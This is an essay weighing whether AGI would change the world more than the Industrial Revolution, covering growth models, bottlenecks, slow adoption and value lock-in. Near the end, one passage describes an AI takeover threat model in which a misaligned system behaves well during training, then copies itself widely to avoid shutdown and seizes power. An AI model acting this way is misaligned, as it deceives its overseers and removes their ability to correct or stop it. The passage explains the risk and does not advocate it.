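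Falling computing prices could speed up growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computation halves about every two and a half years. They also describe an early model by Robin Hanson that relied on this trend. Once machines can do most jobs in that model, economic growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40%, roughly the rate at which computing improves.

All these growth rates apply to an economy that has already built its machine workforce. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million machine workers, fewer than the American labour force, so even very cheap machine labour would take time to exceed human labour.

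Another objection is that more workers do not necessarily make people richer. If the world's population doubled, output might double while income per person stayed the same. Machine workers are not consumers, so the existing population would have to consume the extra output, and might not want twenty times as much of what it already buys. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this, especially if AI cannot speed up research. But they point out that giving everyone the living standard of a country's richest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude without any new technology. The objection is therefore stronger against growth that continues for centuries than against a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

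### When automated research makes growth speed up

So far technology has stood still, and growth has been fast but steady. Whether it would accelerate depends on how much additional research achieves. A common model of innovation has the form

growth of *A* = constant × *I*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*φ*

Here *I* is the amount of research. The exponent *λ* measures how much faster progress becomes when more research happens at once, and *φ* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. For technology to grow at a steady rate, *I*^*λ* has to rise as fast as *A*^*φ*. Research that grows by 1 per cent a year can therefore support technological growth of *λ*/*φ* per cent a year. This ratio, *r*, is the return to research.

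While people do the research, it cannot grow much faster than the population for long. Automated researchers remove that limit, because a fixed share of output can buy more of them as output grows. Let *d* be the returns to scale in production, so that *d* is 1 if doubling all the machines doubles output. A 1% rise in output then pays for 1% more machines, which raise output by *d* per cent, and for 1% more research, which eventually raises it by another *r* per cent. Growth speeds up if the total is larger than the rise that paid for it, that is, if

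*r* + *d* > 1

If the sum is exactly 1, growth stays steady. If it is below 1, growth fades because each round produces a smaller one. If it is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and output in the equations becomes infinite on a definite date, as in Roodman's model.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applies this reasoning to the long acceleration that Roodman modelled. AI that replaced labour could restart that acceleration, because every important input would again grow with output.

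### What is known about the returns

The most widely used estimate of *r* comes from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compared American productivity growth with the research effort behind it. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of about 0.32 for the whole economy from this study, so the condition holds for any *d* above 0.68. A simple argument for why *d* should be 1 is that an exact copy of every factory, with its machines and materials, ought to produce as much as the original. Scarce land or energy could make *d* smaller, but it would have to fall a long way before growth stopped accelerating.

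Acceleration can be slow even when the condition is met. With *r* at 0.32 and both *d* and *λ* at 1, Erdil and Besiroglu's equations imply that the growth rate rises roughly with the fourth root of output, so output would have to increase about 13,000-fold for the growth rate to rise tenfold. An economy that started at 3.3% growth a year would take about 124 years to reach infinite output in the model, while one that started at 20% would take about 21. At this return to research, the second feedback adds little within a lifetime unless machine labour is already cheap.

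Returns may be much higher in AI research. If better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, those researchers could improve the software further without any new hardware. The condition is stricter here because no added machines contribute to growth, so *r* alone must exceed 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that it probably does, since AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. In an example from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the growth rate of software quality rises with quality to the power 0.39. Quality must then double about 8.5 times, a roughly 360-fold improvement, before progress is ten times as fast.

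Software gains on that scale could make an expensive machine worker cheap. A 360-fold gain in efficiency would cut the cost in the table's last row from $150,000 to about $400, excluding the cost of any robot. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that "software quality" usually combines two kinds of improvement. Greater efficiency lets AI do the same tasks with less computing, and greater capability lets it do new tasks. Only efficiency directly lowers the cost of work that AI can already do. A rapid gain in efficiency could therefore make coding almost free without lowering the cost of plumbing.

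The estimates also come from a period when the number of researchers grew fairly slowly, and they may not hold if that number grows a thousandfold in a few years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research outside steady growth as something economists still need to measure. One reason it might be lower is that research is hard to divide among many researchers working at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. Productivity will not double in ten minutes however many engineers join the project, because they have to find, make and test improvements in sequence. Similarly, a million automated researchers will achieve little if most of them repeat the same experiment.

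Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell adds a limit on how many can usefully work at once, which better tools can raise:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the amount of research, the standard result holds.
- If it rises more slowly than research but faster than technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but later.
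- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate forever.

Nobody has measured how fast this limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, to see when adding agents stops helping. His argument weakens Forethought's inference, because an explosion on fixed hardware requires software to improve faster than research grows, but that may not be enough. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

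Software is only one part of the feedback loop. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that feedback from software alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip designs alone and about 80% for the production of more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in many sectors at once, where progress in one helps research in the others and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In its simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. This result shows that feedback loops can cause explosive growth together even when each is too weak to cause it alone. The six years are not a forecast, because the simulation follows recent trends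 in AI progress and no real economy can produce infinite output.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which firms use accumulated data to automate more tasks. Data or capital alone produces only finite growth, but together they make output infinite in finite time. The model treats all tasks as alike, so it leaves out the possibility that a few very difficult ones would hold back the rest.

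### Fast growth without an explosion

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), written for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume, presents one of the clearest models in which output never becomes infinite. Restrepo assumes that enough computing can do any kind of work, including physical work by controlling machinery. He calls a task a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing without more of it. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while live theatre probably is not. In the model, machines take over every bottleneck as computing becomes abundant, and in the long run output grows at the same rate as the supply of computing.

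Automated science makes growth faster still. If computing grows at rate *g* and the return to research is *r*, output grows at *g* × (1 + *r*). Restrepo stresses that this need not lead to a growth explosion, which would require an exploding supply of computing. But his model takes the growth of computing as given, so higher output does not pay for more chips. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output does pay for more machines. Much of the disagreement about infinite growth comes from whether models include this feedback, and much less comes from different views of what AI could do.

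Restrepo's steady growth could also be extremely fast. He reports that the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. If it kept growing at that pace after full automation, output would too. With *r* at 0.32, automated science would raise growth to about 38% a year. But computing was a small part of the economy in those years, so it could grow by taking a larger share of spending. Once it made up most of the economy, its growth would depend on further saving and cheaper chips.

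In Restrepo's model, people would never earn more than the cost of the computing that could replace them. Total wages would still be higher than before AGI, provided that no other resource, such as land, became scarce, but their share of all income would shrink towards zero. British wages lagged behind output for decades during the Industrial Revolution and then caught up. In Restrepo's model, wages would never catch up, so AGI could change who receives income more than industrialisation did, even if output grew at a moderate rate.

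Other economists in the NBER volume focus on what would slow the change. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models how the speed of research depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold research back. In their introduction, Agrawal and colleagues conclude from his chapter that AI able to do many research tasks matters more than AI that is brilliant at a few. In another chapter, Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb predict that firms will at first make little use of genius-level AI, because they designed most of their routines to avoid problems that need a genius. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, finds it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but expects the tasks that improve slowly to delay the acceleration.

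### How likely the objections are to prevent it

According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Their own review rated how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth, using fixed terms where "unlikely" means 10–33% and "very unlikely" means 1–10%.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reply |
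|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | Restrictions would have to last for decades, almost everywhere |
| Land, energy or physical capital runs short | Unlikely | Output could first grow about a hundredfold |
| Automation takes many decades | Unlikely | 30–40 years seems the slowest plausible pace |
| Unreliable or misaligned AI needs human supervision | Unlikely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
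| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Past errors show little consistent bias |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely | Cheap machine labour could be enough by itself |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Very unlikely | These are probably too small a share of the economy |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them let savings buy labour |
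| Physical laws limit output | Very unlikely | The limits are still orders of magnitude away |

On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers defeated the bans, and England repealed them by the 1840s. But England was trying to keep foreigners from using technology that it used freely itself, so the bans' failure is weak evidence about whether governments could restrict AI at home. Erdil and Besiroglu's better argument is that AI will become cheaper to train, which would make a lasting worldwide restriction increasingly hard to enforce.

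The reply about resources is more persuasive. Towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries around a thousand times the energy that people use. So even if output needed land and energy in fixed proportion, it could grow about a hundredfold, as much as it did between 1820 and 2019. At 30% a year, that would take less than eighteen years. A shortage of land might then end explosive growth, but only after a change as large as the whole industrial era.

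Automation could be too slow to cause explosive growth and still have an enormous effect. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of output rising 10,000-fold over eighty years. Growth would average about 12% a year, well below their 30% threshold for explosive growth, but the total increase would be a hundred times as large as the increase since 1820. Many of the objections in their table would have to be much stronger to keep AGI's effect below that of the Industrial Revolution than to keep growth below 30%.

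Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" (33–66% on their scale) if AGI arrives. They consider a probability below 20% unreasonably low. They also warn against high confidence in explosive growth, because the forecast applies economic models to conditions nobody has observed, and because institutions may matter more to growth than they do in these models.

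Their conclusion depends heavily on how correlated the objections are. If the nine were independent and each had the midpoint probability of its range, there would be only about a 24% chance that none of them would prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu give a higher figure because they expect the objections to be right or wrong together. For example, if advanced AI is very good at solving problems, it could find ways around several shortages at once, and governments would have more to lose by restricting it. That is plausible, but they do not estimate how strong the correlation is.

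## Why bottlenecks could keep the effect smaller

The argument for explosive growth requires machines to do nearly all work. If people still have to do some essential part of it, that part becomes a bottleneck, and total output depends on how much of it they can do. Economists who expect AI to have a moderate effect rely heavily on bottlenecks, which could remain even if AI becomes extremely capable.

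### Spending shifts to whatever stays expensive

Farming shows how this works. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that a single combine harvester now does the work of dozens of people threshing grain by hand. But people did not start eating dozens of times as much. They bought somewhat more and better food and spent the rest of their money on other things, so farming shrank to a small share of the economy in rich countries.

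Suppose 60 of every 100 workers farm. If output per farmer rises tenfold and people eat twice as much, 12 farmers are enough and the other 48 can make something else. A second tenfold improvement can free at most the remaining 12. Once only two workers in 100 farm, growing food with no workers at all would free only those two.

In 1967, the economist William Baumol described how sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones, including many services, expand. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and concluded that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

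Later technologies followed the same pattern as farming. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle cites William Nordhaus's finding that an hour of comfortable reading light took three hours of labour to buy in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second in the late twentieth. Electricity generation now makes up about 2% of the British economy, and printing 0.5%.

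Computing is the closest precedent for AI. Charles Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers calculate almost instantly, but people still decide what to calculate. American growth stayed near 2% a year over that period. The blog Conversable Economist suggests in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) that a forecaster in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become might well have expected most workers to be obsolete by now.

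### How much depends on the last tasks

The size of this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. If the elasticity is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of any one task makes output infinite. If it is below 1, every task is essential and the scarce ones limit total output.

At an elasticity of 0.5, the economy behaves like a job done in stages, where the total time is the sum of the times for each stage:

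1/*Y* = *a*₁/*X*₁ + *a*₂/*X*₂ + …

Here *Y* is output, each *X* is the amount of one task that the economy performs, and each *a* is that task's importance. Each term's share of the sum equals the share of spending that goes to its task. If AI makes tasks that account for a share *s* of spending free and unlimited, their terms fall to zero and 1 − *s* of the sum remains, so output rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level.

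In that calculation, the displaced workers stay idle. If people originally did all the tasks, and the workers displaced by AI spread evenly over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − *s*) times as many workers. Output then rises by the same factor again, to 1/(1 − *s*)² times its original level. For any other elasticity *σ* below 1, the exponent on 1/(1 − *s*) is *σ*/(1 − *σ*) if the displaced workers stay idle and 1/(1 − *σ*) if they move to the remaining tasks.

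The table shows how many times its old level output would reach, both at 0.5 and at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use.

| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.5, workers idle | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers idle | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

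World income per person rose about thirteenfold between 1820 and 2019, and Britain's acceleration raised incomes about 6.6-fold. Free and unlimited machine labour in half of all tasks would raise output by less than either figure in every column. In 90% of tasks, it would raise output far more than thirteenfold if the elasticity is 0.5 and workers move to the remaining tasks, but less than threefold if the elasticity is 0.3 and they don't move.

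The last few tasks matter so much because each halving of the share of tasks not yet automated multiplies output by the same factor. With an elasticity of 0.5 and mobile workers, that factor is four, whether automation rises from zero to 50% of tasks or from 90% to 95%. AGI does "nearly all" intellectual work by definition, but the formula gives very different results depending on how much work is left.

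Whether workers move depends mainly on the time allowed. *GATE* (2025), which models AI automation, treats workers moving and not moving as extremes. By default it assumes they move without friction, which it acknowledges may overstate how quickly AI affects the economy. A programmer who loses a job this year may never become an electrician. Over a century, though, most of the labour that farming no longer needed moved into other work, so the columns with mobile workers are the better guide to AGI's eventual effect.

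The elasticity is harder to determine. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. At 0.75, automating half of all tasks would multiply output by 8 or 16. But these estimates may overstate the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti explain that firms automate more tasks when machines become cheaper, which makes capital and labour appear easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are.

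Bottlenecks would limit the effect most if AGI arrived without robots. Labour receives about two thirds of American output, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. They calculate that free and unlimited cognitive labour would raise output by only about 18% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. That figure excludes anything the displaced half of the workforce could produce in other jobs. If those workers moved to physical jobs, doubling the labour available there, and capital stayed the same, output would rise by about 48%. With the same move and an elasticity of 0.5, output would double.

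So if AGI did only intellectual work, and technology otherwise stood still, it would raise incomes far less than industrialisation did. But technology would not stand still. Research and engineering are intellectual work, so AGI could improve the machines that do everything else, including robots.

### Why automation has not sped up growth so far

Automation could continue for a very long time without making growth unusually fast. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, and growth is steady even as the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year eventually produces growth of about 2% a year, the American average.

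Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They also estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. Improving the machines at those tasks added little because other tasks held output back.

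The evidence is fragile because Jones and Tonetti estimated the pace of automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improved at a typical task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the tool's estimate of automation is twice the true amount, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

They then project two futures in which machines also help to produce ideas:

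- If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate.
- If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

In the slower scenario, the economy looks almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3% of tasks forever. Slow growth in the coming decades would therefore be weak evidence of how large the final effect will be.

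The slower projection is also a poor forecast of what AGI would do, because it assumes that machines keep taking over tasks at roughly the historical pace, whereas AGI could by definition do nearly all intellectual tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that the two groups disagree largely because economists regard bottlenecks, or weak links, as serious constraints. They also disagree about the pace of automation. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), from the blog Bayesian Investor, responds to Jones by forecasting growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation sooner than Jones does.

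Bottlenecks also attract investment, because when one task holds up everything else, its price rises, and so does the reward for automating it. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation*, if tasks are poor substitutes for each other, firms direct capital to the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps advancing. Baumol's pattern limits the gain from automating a given set of tasks, but it also gives firms a reason to automate more of them. This argument doesn't apply to tasks that can't be automated no matter how much firms spend.

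Rapid automation can make growth very fast for a while, even if people never stop doing many of the tasks. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI reports that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. The bottleneck formula shows how this is possible. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers free to move to the remaining tasks, automating 30% of tasks doubles output. If that took four years, growth would average about 20% a year and then fall back.

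Even explosive growth doesn't guarantee a large total effect. If AI took over half of all tasks in ten years and then stopped, output would grow by about 15% a year for a decade, but people would end up only four times as rich. That is a smaller gain than the one from the faster growth that began with the Industrial Revolution.

### What the next fifteen years would need

The most detailed recent case against rapid growth comes from Moll and Imas, who describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already under way. They also accept that standard growth theory allows growth of 10% or even 100% a year. Their argument is that double-digit growth would require five assumptions to hold together:

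- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of on messy jobs, services that depend on human relationships, or scarce physical inputs.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

Moll and Imas's baseline of 4–5% annual growth covers only the next ten to fifteen years, and Moll has bet money against much faster growth. At 4.5% a year, the economy would nearly double in fifteen years, making it about 1.4 times as large as it would be with 2% growth. Moll and Imas recommend thinking about such totals before choosing a growth rate, because people who would hesitate to predict a tenfold rise in income in fifteen years may casually predict 16.6% annual growth, which is equivalent.

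Their first two assumptions look the most doubtful over that period. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow, firms would need years to build enough robots and chips, and people would keep paying for plumbers and nurses in the meantime. The fifth assumption may not be necessary. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, sufficiently cheap machine workers produced growth of about 33% a year without any improvement in technology, but only after the economy had built those workers.

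The assumption about buyers addresses an old worry that automation will reduce demand. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay on Imas's Substack, quotes the writer Martin Ford's argument that automation undermines mass markets because the people who lose their wages are also the customers. But selling machine-made goods still produces income for somebody. Owners could spend it or invest it in more machines, and governments could tax it and pay it out. Demand would fall short only if these together failed to replace the lost wages. Such a shortfall could last for some years, but it would have to last for generations to keep AGI's total effect small.

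Moll and Imas say they are not arguing about the economy of 2080 or 2100, so a person could accept their whole case and still believe AGI will eventually change the world more than the Industrial Revolution did.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about organisations in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful applications and from adoption, each with its own timescale. They find that in high-stakes fields, most systems for predicting people's outcomes still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Modern methods are absent largely for safety reasons, because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every setting.

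One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new systems slowly.

Better AI would remove some of these reasons for caution, since a reliable system needs fewer safeguards. But a hospital would still need time to learn that the system was reliable. The argument doesn't depend on AI being weak. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan imagined chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. The post objects that such a technology would hardly be "normal", but *AI as Normal Technology* uses that word even for electricity.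 In slides about the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 restatement of this argument, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability. Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials take years.

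Kapoor and colleagues treat such an obstacle as "only the *starting point* of analysis". They ask whether computer simulations could replace some trials and whether regulators could work differently. A bottleneck that people can reform may not last, so their view gives weaker support for a small final effect. The rewards for reform could be large. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AI-based research could give the average person now alive several more decades of healthy life. Average life expectancy rose by about 36 years after industrialisation, so AGI might come close to matching the Industrial Revolution on that measure even if output grew slowly.

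*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, grants that they are probably "closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Bottlenecks that delay AI's effects would not necessarily make them smaller.

AGI could multiply income by a hundred and still leave people only about twice as rich as on the old trend, if the rise took two centuries and accounted for all the growth in that time. Growth would average 2.3% a year, while ordinary growth of 2% a year would raise incomes 52-fold over the same period. If past growth came mostly from automation, as Jones and Tonetti estimate, AGI could be a continuation of that process. But adoption would have to take centuries for this to happen, and Narayanan and Kapoor speak of decades.

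### What people would still want from people

Coyle focuses on demand. Most studies of AI estimate how much it could raise productivity, and few examine what people would use the extra productivity for. She argues that economic value comes from meeting human needs, and that problems technology has already solved do not drive growth. If AGI makes many cognitive activities cheap, its share of the economy will fall, as electricity's did. She expects value to move towards trust, human relationships and handmade goods.

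Coyle's forecast about shares is plausible, but it doesn't imply a small effect. Farming's share fell because farmers became more productive, and the food they grow is as necessary as ever. In the bottleneck formula, the share of spending on automated tasks falls to zero while output may rise a hundredfold. She calls electricity both fundamental and unimportant, meaning that the economy could not exist without it but no longer grows because of it.

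The same distinction applies to Jones and Tonetti's estimate that unlimited software would add only about 2% to output. That is the gain from adding more software when it is already plentiful. Losing all software would reduce output by much more, and that loss comes closer to measuring how much software has changed the world.

The stronger part of Coyle's case is that people might want some services specifically from other people. Fans who enjoy human skill, for example, would not watch robots play in the World Cup for long. But such preferences would limit the total effect only if they covered a large share of spending. Suppose machines did all other work for free, all workers moved into human-only services, and the elasticity was 0.5. Output would rise less than thirteenfold only if people now spend more than 28% of their money on work they would insist on getting from a person, and less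 than 6.6-fold only if they spend more than 39%. At an elasticity of 0.3, the thresholds fall to about 17% and 27%.

Those thresholds are high, but not absurdly high. Health care, schooling and care for children and the elderly together account for a large share of spending in rich countries. But much of the work in these sectors involves no human contact that people value. A patient may want a nurse's company but not care who reads the scan or cleans the ward. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, including comforting a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. A capable robot could take over the rewiring, since people don't hire electricians for human contact.

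Some human-only work may also resemble live theatre, which is probably not a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense, because people might pay a lot for it and still become much richer in every other way.

### Which bottlenecks would outlast AGI

Many of these obstacles apply to AI that can do only part of the work, so AGI would remove some of them by definition. Others would remain, though capable robots would greatly reduce them.

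| Bottleneck | If AGI does only intellectual work | If AGI also runs capable robots |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement and open-ended research | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears |
| Manual work | Remains | Disappears as firms build enough robots |
| Work that people want from people | Remains | Remains |
| Land, energy and materials | Remain | Remain, but leave room for a very large increase |
| Trials, regulation and firms' habits | Remain, mainly as delays | Remain, mainly as delays |
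| Too few buyers | Possible | Possible, and more likely if wages fall |

Computers failed to speed up growth, but people still had to decide which problems computers should solve. AGI could decide that too, so the experience with computers is good evidence about AI that does half of an office job and much weaker evidence about AI that does all of it.

The case for a smaller effect depends most on manual work. If robots remained expensive or clumsy for a century, AGI could be brilliant at research and still leave most physical work to people. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which free robots or AI systems replace every worker. Growth is then limited only by how fast factories, machines and infrastructure can produce more of themselves. Anyone who expects AGI to have a modest eventual effect on output therefore needs to explain why it would fail to produce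 good, cheap robots, or why people would reserve a large part of their spending for work done by other people.

Neither reason would limit the harm AGI could do. Jones points out that although weak links delay the benefits of AI, they may make its risks arrive sooner, because damage to one link can disable the whole chain. Someone could use AI to attack the financial system without first automating the rest of the economy.

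## Whether AGI would change the long-run future more or less

If AGI led to human extinction, or let one government stay in power for a million years, it could change the world's trajectory more than the Industrial Revolution did, even if economic growth never set a record. Bottlenecks in output are therefore not enough to show that AGI would matter less. A sceptic also needs a reason to think such outcomes are very unlikely, would not last, or should not count for much.

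### How AGI could have a lasting effect

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) surveys the decisions people might face if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. Many would be hard to reverse. Those with the longest-lasting effects concern human extinction, extreme concentration of power, values that become fixed, and the treatment of digital minds.

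An AI takeover is one way humanity could go extinct. People who make this argument expect that AI systems will outthink people and that many of these systems will pursue goals. If developers fail to give them the intended goals, the systems may achieve their goals more fully by removing people's ability to interfere. Developers can now penalise bad behaviour they notice, but this stops working once they can't recognise it. A system could also behave well during training and seize power later, after copying itself so widely that nobody could shut it down. Some people might survive a takeover, but they would have lost control of the future.

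People could also use weapons designed with AI on each other. The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europeans, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that an engineered disease could spread faster and kill nearly everyone who caught it. But MacAskill (2020) writes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that humanity would very likely recover even if an asteroid destroyed advanced civilisation, because farming arose independently in several places and industry followed within thousands of years. A disaster might therefore matter little in the very long run unless it killed everyone or prevented recovery.

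Concentration of power could last if AI replaced the people a dictator needs. Past dictators have all depended on soldiers, police and officials, who could desert them or refuse orders. AI that obeyed one leader could do the same jobs without that risk. AGI limited to intellectual work could replace the officials and monitor the population, but the leader would still need human soldiers, so the most extreme version of this argument assumes capable robots.

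A country or company could also use a temporary lead to claim resources that keep it ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Russia, whose territory grew fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Modern Russia is powerful largely because it inherited that land. They think the same could happen in space on a much larger scale, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

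Finally, AGI could add a new population to the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the possibility of thousands of AI and robot assistants for each person. Even a thousand each would be about eight trillion, far more than the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. If they were all conscious, most of the world's experiences would be theirs, and early laws about their treatment could affect them for a very long time. But nobody knows what makes something conscious, so their welfare might not be an issue. Companies would also have commercial reasons to train AI to deny that it can suffer, whether or not it can, which would make it harder to discover if we were wrong.

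### How values could last for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed argument about permanence. It defines lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run futures remain likely. It argues that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Such an institution would have to preserve its values, keep acting on them, and defend itself.

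Written texts preserve values only roughly. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a new technology. An institution with AGI could instead store an artificial mind that understood its founders' values, and consult it about each new case. Copies would protect the stored mind from damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of containing an error, a computer that accepts the majority value will be wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five. This assumes that errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies in many different places.

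Acting on the values is harder, because AI systems that keep learning might slowly change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind for every important decision, or have many copies vote. It could also halt any research that seemed likely to change its values.

To defend itself, the institution would need to begin with more economic and military power than all its rivals combined. It could then watch for anyone building powerful weapons or a competing institution. A natural disaster could destroy it only by striking the whole planet, and an AI civilisation that did not need sunlight for energy could survive even the dust from a large asteroid impact.

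Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but they are less sure that AI systems would keep the same goals, since they cannot rule out every cause of drift. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. They expect misaligned AI to end up in control if people keep building more AI without ever learning to give it the goals they intend. That failure could therefore also produce a lasting change, but a different one.

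Finnveden and colleagues say much more about whether this is possible than about how likely it is, and their main conclusion assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. They do offer some reasons why people might want one. If AGI sped up political and technological change, leaders who wanted to stay safe and in power for the rest of their lives would have to make society much more stable, and might then need little extra effort to go further. Also, even a 0.1% chance each year of entering a permanently stable state would add up to a 63% chance within a thousand years.

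That calculation holds only if the yearly chance stays above zero, which nobody can show. Karnofsky relied on lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he lists it among the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

### Why a modest probability can dominate

In the earlier example, an outcome with a one in ten chance supplied two thirds of the expected effect. A lasting outcome can supply an even larger share because its effects continue for so long. A simple way to include duration is to multiply the size of an effect per century by the number of centuries it lasts. Suppose the Industrial Revolution has an effect of 1 per century for 10,000 years, a total of 100. The last column below shows how likely each outcome would have to be to give AGI the same expected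 effect on its own.

| Possible effect of AGI | Size per century | Duration | Total | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regime keeps power | 0.2 | 100,000 years | 200 | 50% |
| One regime keeps power | 0.2 | 1 million years | 2,000 | 5% |
| Humanity dies out | 1 | 1 billion years | 10 million | 0.001% |

The billion years in the last row is MacAskill's rough figure for how long the Earth will remain habitable. MacAskill also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and attributes almost two thirds of that risk to misaligned superintelligence. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is therefore about one in ten, which is ten thousand times the probability needed in the table. Even if Ord overestimated the risk a hundredfold, the expected effect would still be far larger than the Industrial Revolution's.

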